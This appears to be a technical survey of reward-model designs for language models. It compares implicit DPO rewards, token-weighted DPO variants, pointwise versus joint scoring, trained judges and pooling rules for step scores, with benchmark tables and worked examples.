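| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 47.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

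The DPO reward was close to Q-RM at picking whole solutions in the familiar format, but it was clearly worse at finding errors in the new format for three of the four base models. Prefix training closed that gap while keeping the reward a log ratio, so using a log ratio doesn't necessarily make an implicit model transfer poorly. But the new method changes the labels, the loss and the length normalisation together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Gao and colleagues didn't test paraphrases.

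The best way to weight the prefixes depended on how the score was used. With the smallest Qwen model, giving later prefixes more weight raised average best-of-n accuracy on one set of problems from 45.2% to 46.5%, while giving earlier prefixes more weight raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1.

### Token-level versions of direct preference optimization

Ordinary DPO gives each token's log ratio equal weight. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes alternatives that weight the tokens, train on a selected few, or add richer supervision. Their developers mostly want a better language model, so they evaluate the text it writes rather than how accurately its implicit reward ranks responses. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about reward models.

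Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that two well-known variants, TDPO and TIS-DPO, still assume that a preference applies to the response as a whole, even though TDPO penalizes drift at each token and TIS-DPO weights tokens by importance. Their method instead applies a Bradley-Terry model at each position. If the chosen response is "Rinse in cold water" and the rejected one is "Ask a dry cleaner", the third comparison is between "cold" after "Rinse in" and "dry" after "Ask a". Because one opening may already be better than the other, the method includes a correction term.

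Nguyen and colleagues report average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With Llama 3 8B, the averages were 66.2 for DPO, 67.9 for TDPO, 66.8 for TIS-DPO and 70.5 for the better version of their own method. With Mistral 7B, they were 59.3, 58.4, 59.7 and 61.0 in the same order, so TDPO did worse than DPO.

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) keep the sum but multiply each token's reward by a weight that changes during training. They cite an earlier finding that implicit rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks, and suggest that this reflects an early stage of training. In one training run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight at an early stage were still in the top fifth at the end. A small network sets the weights from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Uncertainty matters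 because the log ratios varied more during training where the reference model was uncertain. But a large implicit reward may reflect a superficial cue, in which case extra weight could make the problem worse.

On Llama 3 8B, with preference labels from a reward model called ArmoRM, the method won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. Ordinary DPO won 40.8%, and *TGDPO* (2025), another method that weights tokens, won 42.5%. With weights fixed during training, the method won 41.2%, so most of the gain came from updating them. On MT-Bench, a test that grades answers out of ten, the method scored 6.9, compared with 8.2 for ordinary DPO and 7.9 for the model before any preference training. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller drop, to 7.4, when a different reward model supplied the labels.

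## Experiments that score responses separately or together

Scalar heads and implicit rewards are both pointwise designs. When researchers trained pointwise and joint models on the same comparisons, the joint models were usually more accurate, with leads ranging from less than one percentage point to 11. But the largest lead was over a pointwise model that did worse after reward training than its base model had done before it. When both models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, the joint model's lead was about three points or less.

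### Four responses in one input

Yang and colleagues compared the designs on answers to questions about images and videos. They trained joint and pointwise versions of two four-billion-parameter models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. They report training both versions on the same 73,000 preference samples. Two of the six benchmarks ask for the best of four responses, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the other four ask for the better of two.

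| Benchmark | Responses | Molmo2, joint | Molmo2, pointwise | Qwen3-VL, joint | Qwen3-VL, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images) | 2 | 62.1% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | 2 | 73.8% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (images) | 2 | 88.8% | 64.7% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| VideoRewardBench | 2 | 64.3% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 4 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 49.6% |
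| MR²Bench-Video | 4 | 47.1% | 37.6% | 47.5% | 40.6% |
| Average | | 64.8% | 54.0% | 65.1% | 63.0% |

With Molmo2, joint scoring outperformed separate scoring on every benchmark. With Qwen3-VL, it did worse on the three image benchmarks that use pairs and better on the other three. Its advantage was most consistent in picking the best of four responses, where it led by 6.9 to 11.3 points.

The loss may explain part of this, because it changed along with the design. The pointwise models used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs. The joint models used a cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of the best response among all $N$ in the input:

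$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r_i}}$$

For two responses, the joint models' loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss, so the two losses differ only on longer lists, which made up 35% of the full dataset. On those lists, the joint models trained directly on picking the best of several responses, which is also the task in the two benchmarks where they led with both base models. When Yang and colleagues tried a loss that models the complete ranking, the joint Molmo2 model's average fell from 64.8% to 63.8%. That one-point difference is small compared with the joint model's 10.8-point lead with Molmo2, but not compared with its 2.1-point lead with Qwen3-VL.

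The pointwise Molmo2 model also looks badly trained. It averaged 54.0%, while Molmo2 without any reward training averaged 59.7% on the same benchmarks when the researchers asked it to compare pairs. In the Qwen3-VL comparison, five of the joint model's six scores are identical to those of the Qwen3-VL model in the paper's main results, so the two may be the same model. If that model trained on the full 436,000 samples, it had six times as much data as the pointwise one, and its lead may be due entirely to the extra data rather than the design.

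Within the joint design, the choice of head and pooling usually mattered less. The default is a small two-layer network applied to the hidden state of each response's last token. Replacing the network with a single linear layer gave Molmo2 an average accuracy of 64.0%, and averaging the response's hidden states instead of using only the last token's gave 64.6%. Individual benchmarks sometimes changed more than the average. Switching the network's activation function to tanh gave an average of 60.5%, but accuracy was 7 points above the default on VL-RewardBench and 15 points below it on MM-RLHF RewardBench.

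### Two images of the same car

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, kept more of the model fixed. Their reward model judges how realistic the vehicles look in generated driving videos. To make training pairs, they generated each scene three times, with guidance images for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Less guidance produces worse vehicles, so they could crop the same car from the same frame of two versions and label the one with more guidance as better, without human annotators.

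A frozen image model turned each crop into a vector, and the researchers trained only a small head on top of it. The pointwise head scored one vector at a time. The joint head took both vectors, scored them in each order, and halved the difference between the two scores so that swapping the crops would not change which one it chose. On test data the joint head was right 95% of the time and the pointwise head 91%, so joint scoring removed almost half of the errors.

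The joint head's lead can't come from being able to represent cyclic preferences, because the three versions form a simple scale of quality. A likelier reason is that both crops show the same car. A head that receives both vectors can respond to their differences and ignore what they share, while a pointwise head has to recognise poor quality in each car separately.

The comparison has a flaw. The pointwise head ends in a sigmoid, which keeps its scores between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula then applies another sigmoid to the difference between two scores. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted probability can't exceed 0.73 and the loss can't fall below 0.31. The joint head has no such limit. The pointwise head can still rank every pair correctly, but the limit may have made its training less effective.

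The joint head also compares the crops only after the image model has encoded them separately, whereas the responses in Yang and colleagues' model interact at every layer.

### Language models trained on the same preferences

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the most closely matched comparison for text in *IRPM*. They trained four reward models from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people chose the better response and marked how much better it was. One of the two tests was JudgeBench, which contains 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

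| Model | Responses it reads | Output | RMBench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | Number | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | Number | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pointwise judge | 1 | Critique, then a score | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise judge | 2 | Reasoning, then a verdict | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

The regression and Bradley-Terry models both score one response at a time, so the 2.7-point difference between them comes from their training rather than their inputs. The dataset's labels compare responses instead of rating each one, which may have favored the Bradley-Terry model.

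The pairwise judge beat the Bradley-Terry model by 6.1 points, but unlike that model, it also wrote out its reasoning. The pointwise judge, which wrote out its reasoning too, trailed the pairwise judge by only 0.6 points. The pairwise judge did better on RMBench and the pointwise judge did better on JudgeBench, where each accuracy has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. Most of the pairwise judge's lead over the Bradley-Terry model therefore seems to come from how a judge works and is trained, and little of it from reading the second response.

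The scalar head was a weak baseline here as well. It averaged 71.6%, while the same Qwen3 model, without any reward training, averaged 72.9% when Song and colleagues asked it to reason about each response and score it. Jian and colleagues found similar results on RMBench, where training a scalar head lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 71.0% to 70.3% and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 73.2% to 70.9%. On RewardBench, both scalar heads beat their base models by about eight points. Training on tens of thousands of pairs evidently taught them useful preferences, but they lost some of the base models' ability to judge by reasoning. Comparing a joint judge with a scalar head can therefore easily make an advantage that comes from reasoning look like one that comes from joint reading.

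### The same judge reading one response or two

Jian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reading both responses. They gave their trained pointwise judge both responses in one prompt, without training it further, and asked which was better.

| Test | 8B, separately | 8B, together | 14B, separately | 14B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.3% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.7% |
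| RMBench | 78.7% | 81.9% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| RMBench, chat | 66.4% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| RMBench, code | 70.2% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 76.7% |
| RMBench, mathematics | 90.2% | 91.9% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| RMBench, safety | 88.1% | 85.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% |

Scoring responses together raised overall accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 points, well above the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy rose by about eight points on chat but fell on safety. This may be because the quality of a chat answer is a matter of degree, so comparing it with an alternative helps calibrate the score, while the right response to a dangerous request depends mainly on the request.

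The judge's written output suggests another reason for the gain. The judge writes criteria suited to the task before it scores the responses. In one example, a user asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge graded only the weaker response on comprehensiveness when it read the two separately, but applied one set of criteria to both when it read them together. The different criteria didn't change the result here because the scores were far apart, at 8.3 and 4.8, but they could in a closer case. A scalar head writes no criteria, so it wouldn't get this benefit from joint reading.

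Reading more responses together doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues took 13 existing models that can judge by writing text and had each pick the best of four responses in two ways. In one, the model compared all six pairs and chose the response with the most wins. In the other, it read all four responses together and chose directly. On the image benchmark, GPT-5 scored about the same both ways (87.1% with pairs and 87.5% directly). Choosing directly raised the score of Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) from 60.8% to 67.5%, but lowered that of InternVL3 (78 billion) from 65.0% to 52.1% and that of R1-Reward, a reward model that judges by comparing pairs, from 58.8% to 40.0%.

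### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

A pointwise judge normally has to learn from numerical ratings, which cost more to collect than comparisons. Song and colleagues' IRPM and Jian and colleagues' PaTaRM both train a pointwise judge from pairs instead. The judge sees one response at a time and writes several critiques of it, each ending in a score. In IRPM, a score earns a reward if it falls on the right side of the other response's average:

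$$R(s_i^c) = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s_i^c > \bar{s}^{\,r} + \delta\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad R(s_j^r) = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s_j^r < \bar{s}^{\,c} - \delta\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i^c$ and $s_j^r$ are individual scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $\bar{s}^{\,c}$ and $\bar{s}^{\,r}$ are their averages, and $\delta$ is a margin. If the chosen response's scores are 8, 7, 5 and 8 and the rejected response's scores are 6, 7, 4 and 5, the averages are 7 and 5.5. With no margin, the chosen response's 5 and the rejected response's 7 each receive a reward of −1, and the other six scores each receive +1. Reinforcement learning then makes the critiques that led to well-rewarded scores more likely.

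Song and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested an eight-billion-parameter model on RMBench and JudgeBench. The full method averaged 74.0%. The average fell to 72.9% without the margin for strong preferences, and to 70.7% when the model trained on the full dataset, including weak preferences. A version that gave a score without a critique averaged 71.6%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter model with a scalar head. The critique therefore can't be the only source of the judges' advantage. The version without a critique still had a detailed scoring guide in its prompt and was trained by reinforcement learning.

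A smoother reward, closer to the Bradley-Terry model, made training collapse. Each score's reward was the average of $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$ over the other response's scores, so it kept rising as the two responses' scores moved apart. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of each group of critiques and divides by the group's standard deviation. This turns rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 into −1 and +1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart long after they are in the right order. By contrast, the gradient of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as the gap grows.

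Jian and colleagues found a different instability. Their eight-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training when every score on the correct side earned the same reward of 1.3, but not when larger margins earned slightly more. They attribute the collapse to the constant reward. But standard GRPO normalizes rewards of 0 and 1.3 to the same values as rewards of −1 and +1, which worked well for Song and colleagues, so the cause may be something else in the training setup.

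The choice of criteria affected the judge's scores on particular kinds of task more than its average score. PaTaRM's best RewardBench score was 80.4% with only fixed criteria and 81.2% with only criteria that the judge wrote for each case. Fixed criteria did better on ordinary chat (92.5% against 88.6%), while the judge's own criteria did better on difficult chat (70.4% against 64.7%).

Jian and colleagues also flipped training labels at random. When they flipped half the labels, which leaves no information about preferences in the data, a scalar head fell to chance on RewardBench and an ordinary pairwise judge fell from 81.4% to 49.9%. PaTaRM dropped at first and then recovered. It can't have learned preferences from those labels, so its recovery reflects an ability it had before this stage of training. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the pairwise judge finished at 87.2%, slightly above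 the 86.5% it reached on clean labels, so reading responses together seems to tolerate moderate label noise.

A pointwise judge that picks from a fixed scale can give both responses the same score. Such ties occurred in 8.2% of Song and colleagues' test pairs and counted as half right. Averaging eight scores per response cut ties to 0.47% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. Even if every eliminated tie had become a correct verdict, accuracy would have risen by only about 3.9 points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong verdicts.

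In a best-of-8 test, PaTaRM's advantage over a scalar head depended on which model wrote the responses. When the small Qwen3-4B wrote them, PaTaRM's picks beat a reference model's answers 20.0% of the time on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.7% for the scalar head's picks and 14.2% for random ones. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both reward models' picks won 59.9% of the time and random picks won 57.9%.

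### Distilling attention between responses

Another approach keeps the scalar head but trains it to imitate a model that reads both responses. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) argues that a standard reward model lacks two useful kinds of attention: to later tokens in the same text, and between the chosen and rejected responses.

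Zang argues that standard models attend too much to the end of a text. To support this, Zang hid more and more of each test example, starting from the front, and found that accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was missing. But both examples in a pair begin with the same prompt, so hiding the beginning removes little that distinguishes them.

The remedy uses a teacher, a smaller bidirectional model called DeBERTa that has learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reads the chosen and rejected texts together. Attention works by giving each token a query vector and a key vector, and the weight that one token gives another depends on the product of the first token's query and the second token's key:

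$$A_{i\to j} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{Q_i K_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big), \qquad i,j \in \{c, r\}$$

The chosen text $c$ and rejected text $r$ give four blocks of weights, two within a text and two between the texts. The reward model encodes each text separately, but it still produces queries and keys for both. Zang multiplies the queries of one text by the keys of the other to calculate the attention they would have paid each other, and trains the reward model to match the teacher's weights:

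$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \frac{\eta}{4}\sum_{i,j\in\{c,r\}}\frac{1}{l_i}\big\lVert A_{i\to j}^{\text{teacher}} - A_{i\to j}^{\text{simulated}}\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $l_i$ is the length of text $i$, and $\eta$ is the weight of the matching term, which by default covers only the last layer. The simulated attention between texts never enters the hidden states. After training, the teacher is no longer needed and the model scores each response alone through its scalar head, so interaction distillation changes the training signal but not the scoring design.

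Zang trained language models against the distilled reward model and against a standard one, both with eight billion parameters, and had GPT-4o compare their responses. Excluding ties, the language models trained against the distilled reward model won 60.7% of comparisons on helpfulness, 65.6% on harmlessness and 62.0% on summarization. Ties made up 39%, 36% and 21% of the comparisons, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rates to 56.5%, 60.0% and 59.5%.

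Removing the attention matching between texts lowered the win rate on the two dialogue tasks by an average of 2.4 points, while removing the matching within texts lowered it by 8.3. Attention between competing responses, the part that resembles joint scoring, therefore contributed much less than attention to later tokens in the same text. With a teacher that had not been trained on sentence pairs, the win rates were still 54.1% and 61.3%, so part of the gain didn't depend on the teacher's ability to compare texts.

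### The costs of reading responses together

The driving-scene model's formula rules out any dependence on the order of the responses. Yang and colleagues rely on shuffling instead, and they do not report how often a new order changes the winner. Accuracy at least sets a ceiling on such reversals. If a model changes its verdict when two responses trade places, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the pair counts as half right when a test uses both orders equally. With a reversal rate of $f$,

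$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \le 2\,(1-\text{accuracy})$$

Jian and colleagues' larger judge was right 89.7% of the time on RewardBench. If the tests balance the order in which the two responses appear, up to 20.6% of its verdicts, twice its error rate, could depend on that order. Under the same condition, the limit for Song and colleagues' pairwise judge is 31% on RMBench and 58% on JudgeBench. The true rates may be far lower, but good accuracy alone doesn't rule out a large order bias.

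Inconsistent cycles are another drawback, though human labels can contain them too. To build their video benchmark, Yang and colleagues collected about 94,000 human comparisons of responses from 19 models to 497 questions. They had to discard 22% of the recorded preferences to remove every cycle. But each pair of responses received only about 1.1 judgments on average, so chance could account for many of the cycles.

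In experiments by Song and colleagues, a pairwise judge called RRM compared each of eight responses with four others, which took 32 comparisons per prompt. Their pointwise judge needed eight scores. It also spent 210 seconds computing rewards in each training step, compared with 560 seconds for another pairwise judge, RM-R1. The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning.

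The amount of computation depends on where in the model the responses interact. In the driving-scene study, Zhang and colleagues compared 16 videos at a time, which makes 120 pairs for every vehicle in every frame. Because their model encodes each crop separately, it can encode each of the 16 crops once and run only the small head on every pair. A language model that reads both responses together from the first layer onward can't reuse encodings this way.

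### Whether joint reading magnifies style

Most of these results concern accuracy. The pairwise judge's lead on RMBench, the joint head's lead on cars and the joint models' lead at choosing among four responses could all come from learning the same features more precisely or from learning different ones. RMBench offers more direct evidence about features because it presents the same content in several styles. The better response is longer or more elaborately formatted in easy pairs, while the worse response is in hard pairs. The more a model relies on style, the larger the gap between its easy and hard accuracy should be.

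Jian and colleagues report these scores for each stage of their training and for the matched scalar heads:

| Model | 8B, easy | 8B, hard | 8B, gap | 14B, easy | 14B, hard | 14B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reward training | 79.5% | 62.8% | 16.7 | 81.0% | 64.9% | 16.1 |
| Scalar head | 84.6% | 56.2% | 28.4 | 85.8% | 56.2% | 29.6 |
| Judge after supervised training | 79.6% | 52.7% | 26.9 | 79.2% | 54.5% | 24.7 |
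| Judge after reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 74.7% | 8.1 | 86.9% | 73.0% | 13.9 |
| The same judge, reading both responses | 86.5% | 75.6% | 10.9 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 10.8 |

When the trained judge read both responses together, the gap grew by 2.8 points at the smaller model size and shrank by 3.1 points at the larger one. If reading responses side by side increased the influence of style, the gap should have grown at both sizes. These results show no consistent effect, although RMBench changes length and formatting together and doesn't test tone. A scalar head or a judge without this training might behave differently.

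The scalar heads had a far larger gap, at more than 28 points, and were less accurate than their base models on hard pairs. But the judge's gap was nearly as large after supervised training, when it already wrote out its criteria and reasoning, and narrowed only after reinforcement learning. Reliance on style depended much more on the training stage than on whether the judge read the responses separately or together.

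## Experiments on combining token and step scores

A reward model that scores many tokens or steps needs a pooling rule to combine those scores into one for the response, and the choice of rule can change which of two responses scores higher. The choice often has little effect on the accuracy of trained reward models, because training can adapt the language model to the rule. It matters more when the language model stays frozen, or when the goal is to find the step or word that went wrong.

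### What each rule does with one bad step

Suppose a model rates the quality of each step in two five-step responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first response has a single bad step, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The second is mediocre throughout and scores 0.6 at every step.

Last-token pooling keeps only the final score, and the mean, sum, maximum and minimum do what their names suggest. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights from a small learned layer. Softmax-weighted pooling also takes a weighted average, but computes the weights from the scores themselves. To emphasise bad steps, the weight of step $t$ with quality $s_t$ is

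$$w_t = \frac{e^{-s_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights favor the worst step. A very low temperature gives nearly the minimum, and a very high one gives nearly the mean.

| Pooling rule | One bad step | Mediocre throughout | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | 0.60 | One bad step |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.60 | One bad step |
| Sum | 3.70 | 3.00 | One bad step |
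| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | One bad step |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | Mediocre |
| Attention, with 60% of the weight on the bad step | 0.42 | 0.60 | Mediocre |
| Softmax-weighted, temperature 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Mediocre |
| Softmax-weighted, temperature 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | One bad step |

With attention weighting, the mediocre response wins when the bad step gets more than 37.5% of the weight. It would also win if the scores were summed and it had seven steps, because the length alone would raise its total to 4.2.

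The ranking also depends on what each score measures. If it rates the whole response up to that point, a mistake can also lower the scores after it, so the first response might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its last score is 0.1 and its mean is 0.42, so both rules now rank the mediocre response higher. A standard scalar head works this way. It uses only the last hidden state, but that state can reflect an error in the middle of the response.

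No ranking here is right for every task, because one false step invalidates a proof, while a reader may well forgive one weak sentence in a helpful answer.

### Learning step scores from final answers

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find mistakes in math solutions using only labels for whether the final answer is correct. People can label the steps instead, but this is expensive. Another common method has a language model continue from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. That count measures how promising a step is, which can differ from whether the step is correct.

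Jia and colleagues treat the task as multiple-instance learning, a method for data in which each label belongs to a group (a bag) instead of to the instances in it. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Here the bag is a whole solution $\tau$, and each instance is a prefix $\tau_{:t}$, meaning the question and the first $t$ steps. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so

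$$y(\tau) = \max_t\, y(\tau_{:t})$$

If the first error is in step three of five, the prefixes have labels 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, but training uses only the last label, which covers the whole solution. This model predicts errors, whereas the example above rated quality, so taking the maximum of its scores corresponds to taking the minimum quality.

Maximum pooling matches this definition exactly, but it failed when Jia and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on Math-Shepherd, a dataset of 445,000 solutions. On 1,024 incorrect solutions, the trained model's error probabilities stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. Its F1 score for locating errors in the MATH part of ProcessBench improved and then collapsed. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the two always have the same label. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss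 by judging only the final step and giving every earlier step an error probability of zero.

Their replacement is a softmax-weighted sum of the error probabilities $p_t$:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

For the incorrect five-step solution, the loss is $-\log \hat p$. Working it out for three patterns of predictions shows what each rule rewards:

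| Predicted error probabilities | Loss, maximum | Loss, temperature 0.2 | Loss, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the final step) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.905 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (from the first error on) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.219 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximum pooling gives all three patterns the same loss. The softmax-weighted sum penalises the collapsed pattern, and far more at the higher temperature. But a high temperature also pushes the model to flag the first two steps, which are correct. Only correct solutions that begin similarly counteract this, because flagging those steps in them raises the loss.

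Jia and colleagues prove that at a low enough temperature, the true prefix labels are the only minimum of the expected loss, apart from cases with probability zero. The proof assumes that correct prefixes don't appear too much more often in incorrect solutions than in correct ones. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee training will reach this minimum. At very low temperatures, nearly all the weight falls on one prefix, so the model learns very little from the others.

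A higher temperature lowered F1 on GSM8K, which has easy problems and few errors, and raised it on the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. This fits the table, since a higher temperature favors flagging more steps, which helps when there are more errors to find.

Training can also go wrong if gradients pass through the weights. The effect of raising $p_t$ on $\hat p$ is then proportional to $\alpha + p_t - \hat p$. With a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.2, a prefix error probability $p_t$ of 0.1 and a pooled value $\hat p$ of 0.5, this is −0.2, so training on an incorrect solution would lower that prefix's error probability even if the prefix contained the mistake. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants when they compute gradients, which raised average F1 from 62.46 to 64.31.

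### The pooling comparison

To compare pooling rules fairly, Jia and colleagues needed labels that count a solution as wrong if it contains any error. Because a solution can reach the right answer through a mistake, they based the labels on marked errors rather than final answers. They took PRM800K, in which people marked the first error in each solution, and reduced those marks to one label per solution. The resulting set, PRM800K-BALANCED, has 30,000 solutions, half of them with errors.

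A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with each rule. The softmax-weighted sum at a temperature of 0.2 had the highest average F1 on ProcessBench, 64.31, with 78.08 on GSM8K, 69.22 on MATH, 57.19 on OlympiadBench and 52.76 on Omni-MATH. It beat averaging the error probabilities, averaging the hidden states, attention pooling, and conjunctive pooling, which multiplies each step's error probability by a learned attention weight. It also came close to a model trained on the human label for every step.

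Two details may have favored the winning method. First, its temperature was the best of several tested on the same benchmark used for the comparison. Second, the paper's formula for conjunctive pooling divides by the number of steps, even though the attention weights already sum to one. If the experiment used that formula as printed, a ten-step solution could never get an error probability above 0.1.

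With actual final-answer labels from Math-Shepherd, the scores were much lower. The softmax-weighted sum averaged 40.2 with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative and 32.5 for an implicit reward model, which adds up its token scores. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the softmax-weighted sum averaged 37.6, and the implicit model came second with 30.9. The 24-point drop from 64.31 to 40.2 reflects a change of data and base model and is larger than any of these gaps between methods.

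The model also had the highest average accuracy in best-of-n on math problems, at 55.2% against 54.2% for the next-best method. For that test, however, Jia and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead of using the softmax-weighted sum from training. The result is evidence that the step scores are useful, but it doesn't test how well the softmax-weighted sum ranks whole solutions.

All these labels record correctness, and human preference may not follow the same rule. The method carried over to reasoning in subjects such as law and health, with an F1 of 46.01 against 49.45 for training on every step's label, but those labels recorded correctness too. In ordinary conversation, it is not even clear what counts as a step. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", which is true as a whole although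 its first half is false. They report that on general tasks, especially long texts, step scores were less accurate than whole-response scores.

### AdaJudge and the fixed last token

Miao, Liang and Du (2026) tested pooling on human preferences in *AdaJudge*. Their model passes the language model's hidden states through two or three extra transformer blocks. It then pools the resulting states in three ways (last token, mean and attention), scores each pooled state with its own small network, and mixes the three scores with weights that depend on the prompt and response.

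They trained it on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, along with two baselines that had the same base model, data and loss. One baseline used only the last token and the other used only the mean.

| Base model | Pooling | RMBench | RMBench, easy | RMBench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 34.4% | 34.6% | 38.1% | 43.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 59.9% | 90.3% | 26.1% | 53.1% |
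| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 61.5% | 90.8% | 26.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Last token | 67.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Mean | 69.4% | 91.5% | 41.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | AdaJudge | 70.8% | 91.9% | 43.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Last token | 67.3% | 93.1% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Mean | 67.3% | 86.0% | 43.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | AdaJudge | 71.1% | 93.5% | 43.0% | 66.0% |

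In this table, the two baselines on the larger Qwen model both score 67.3% overall on RMBench, but the gap between easy and hard pairs is 58.3 points for the last token and 42.4 for the mean. This gap grows with reliance on length and formatting, so the two rules led to different preferences from the same comparisons, despite the equal overall accuracy.

The difference between last-token and mean pooling may not be stable, though. In the smaller Qwen model without the extra transformer blocks, the gap was 58.6 points with last-token pooling and 50.1 with mean pooling. When Miao and colleagues kept those blocks and changed only the pooling, the gaps were 57.6 and 57.7 points.

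They argue that the last token suits math, where one final answer can be decisive, and that the mean suits safety, where harm may be spread across a response. Their results are mixed. On the smaller Qwen model without the extra blocks, the mean did better on safety (85.8% against 80.8%) and the two were about equal on math. With the blocks, the last token did better on safety (84.7% against 77.0%) and the mean did better on math (68.0% against 65.0%).

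The Phi model's score of 34.4% is well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, though Miao and colleagues call it near-random. Reversing all its verdicts would give about 65.6%, higher than AdaJudge's score on the same base model. The model evidently learned a useful signal with the direction reversed, so the result looks more like a failed training run than proof that one token can't hold enough information.

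AdaJudge's lead over the baselines also comes partly from its extra blocks. On the smaller Qwen model with these blocks, attention pooling alone scored 69.5% on RMBench and 65.1% on JudgeBench, so mixing the three rules added 1.3 and 0.9 points. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, 0.9 points is about three pairs. Without the blocks, mixing scored 69.8% on RMBench and 62.6% on JudgeBench, compared with 69.4% and 64.0% for plain mean pooling.

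### Averaged hidden states in a safety test

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They used best-of-n to pick safer responses from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the scorer read the last token, 18.7% of the chosen responses were unsafe, compared with 31.6% when it averaged over all tokens. Averaging was hardly better than no selection, which left 32.5% unsafe.

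These percentages are toxicity rates, the share of responses to Anthropic's red-team prompts that the classifier Llama Guard 2 marked as unsafe. Deng and colleagues used four sets of prompts and two classifiers, for eight such measures. Selecting by the last token's score did better than averaging on seven. On three of the eight, averaging picked responses that were worse than the unselected ones. For example, on Salad-Bench, Llama Guard 2 marked 43.4% of the responses picked by averaging as unsafe, compared with 35.2% without selection.

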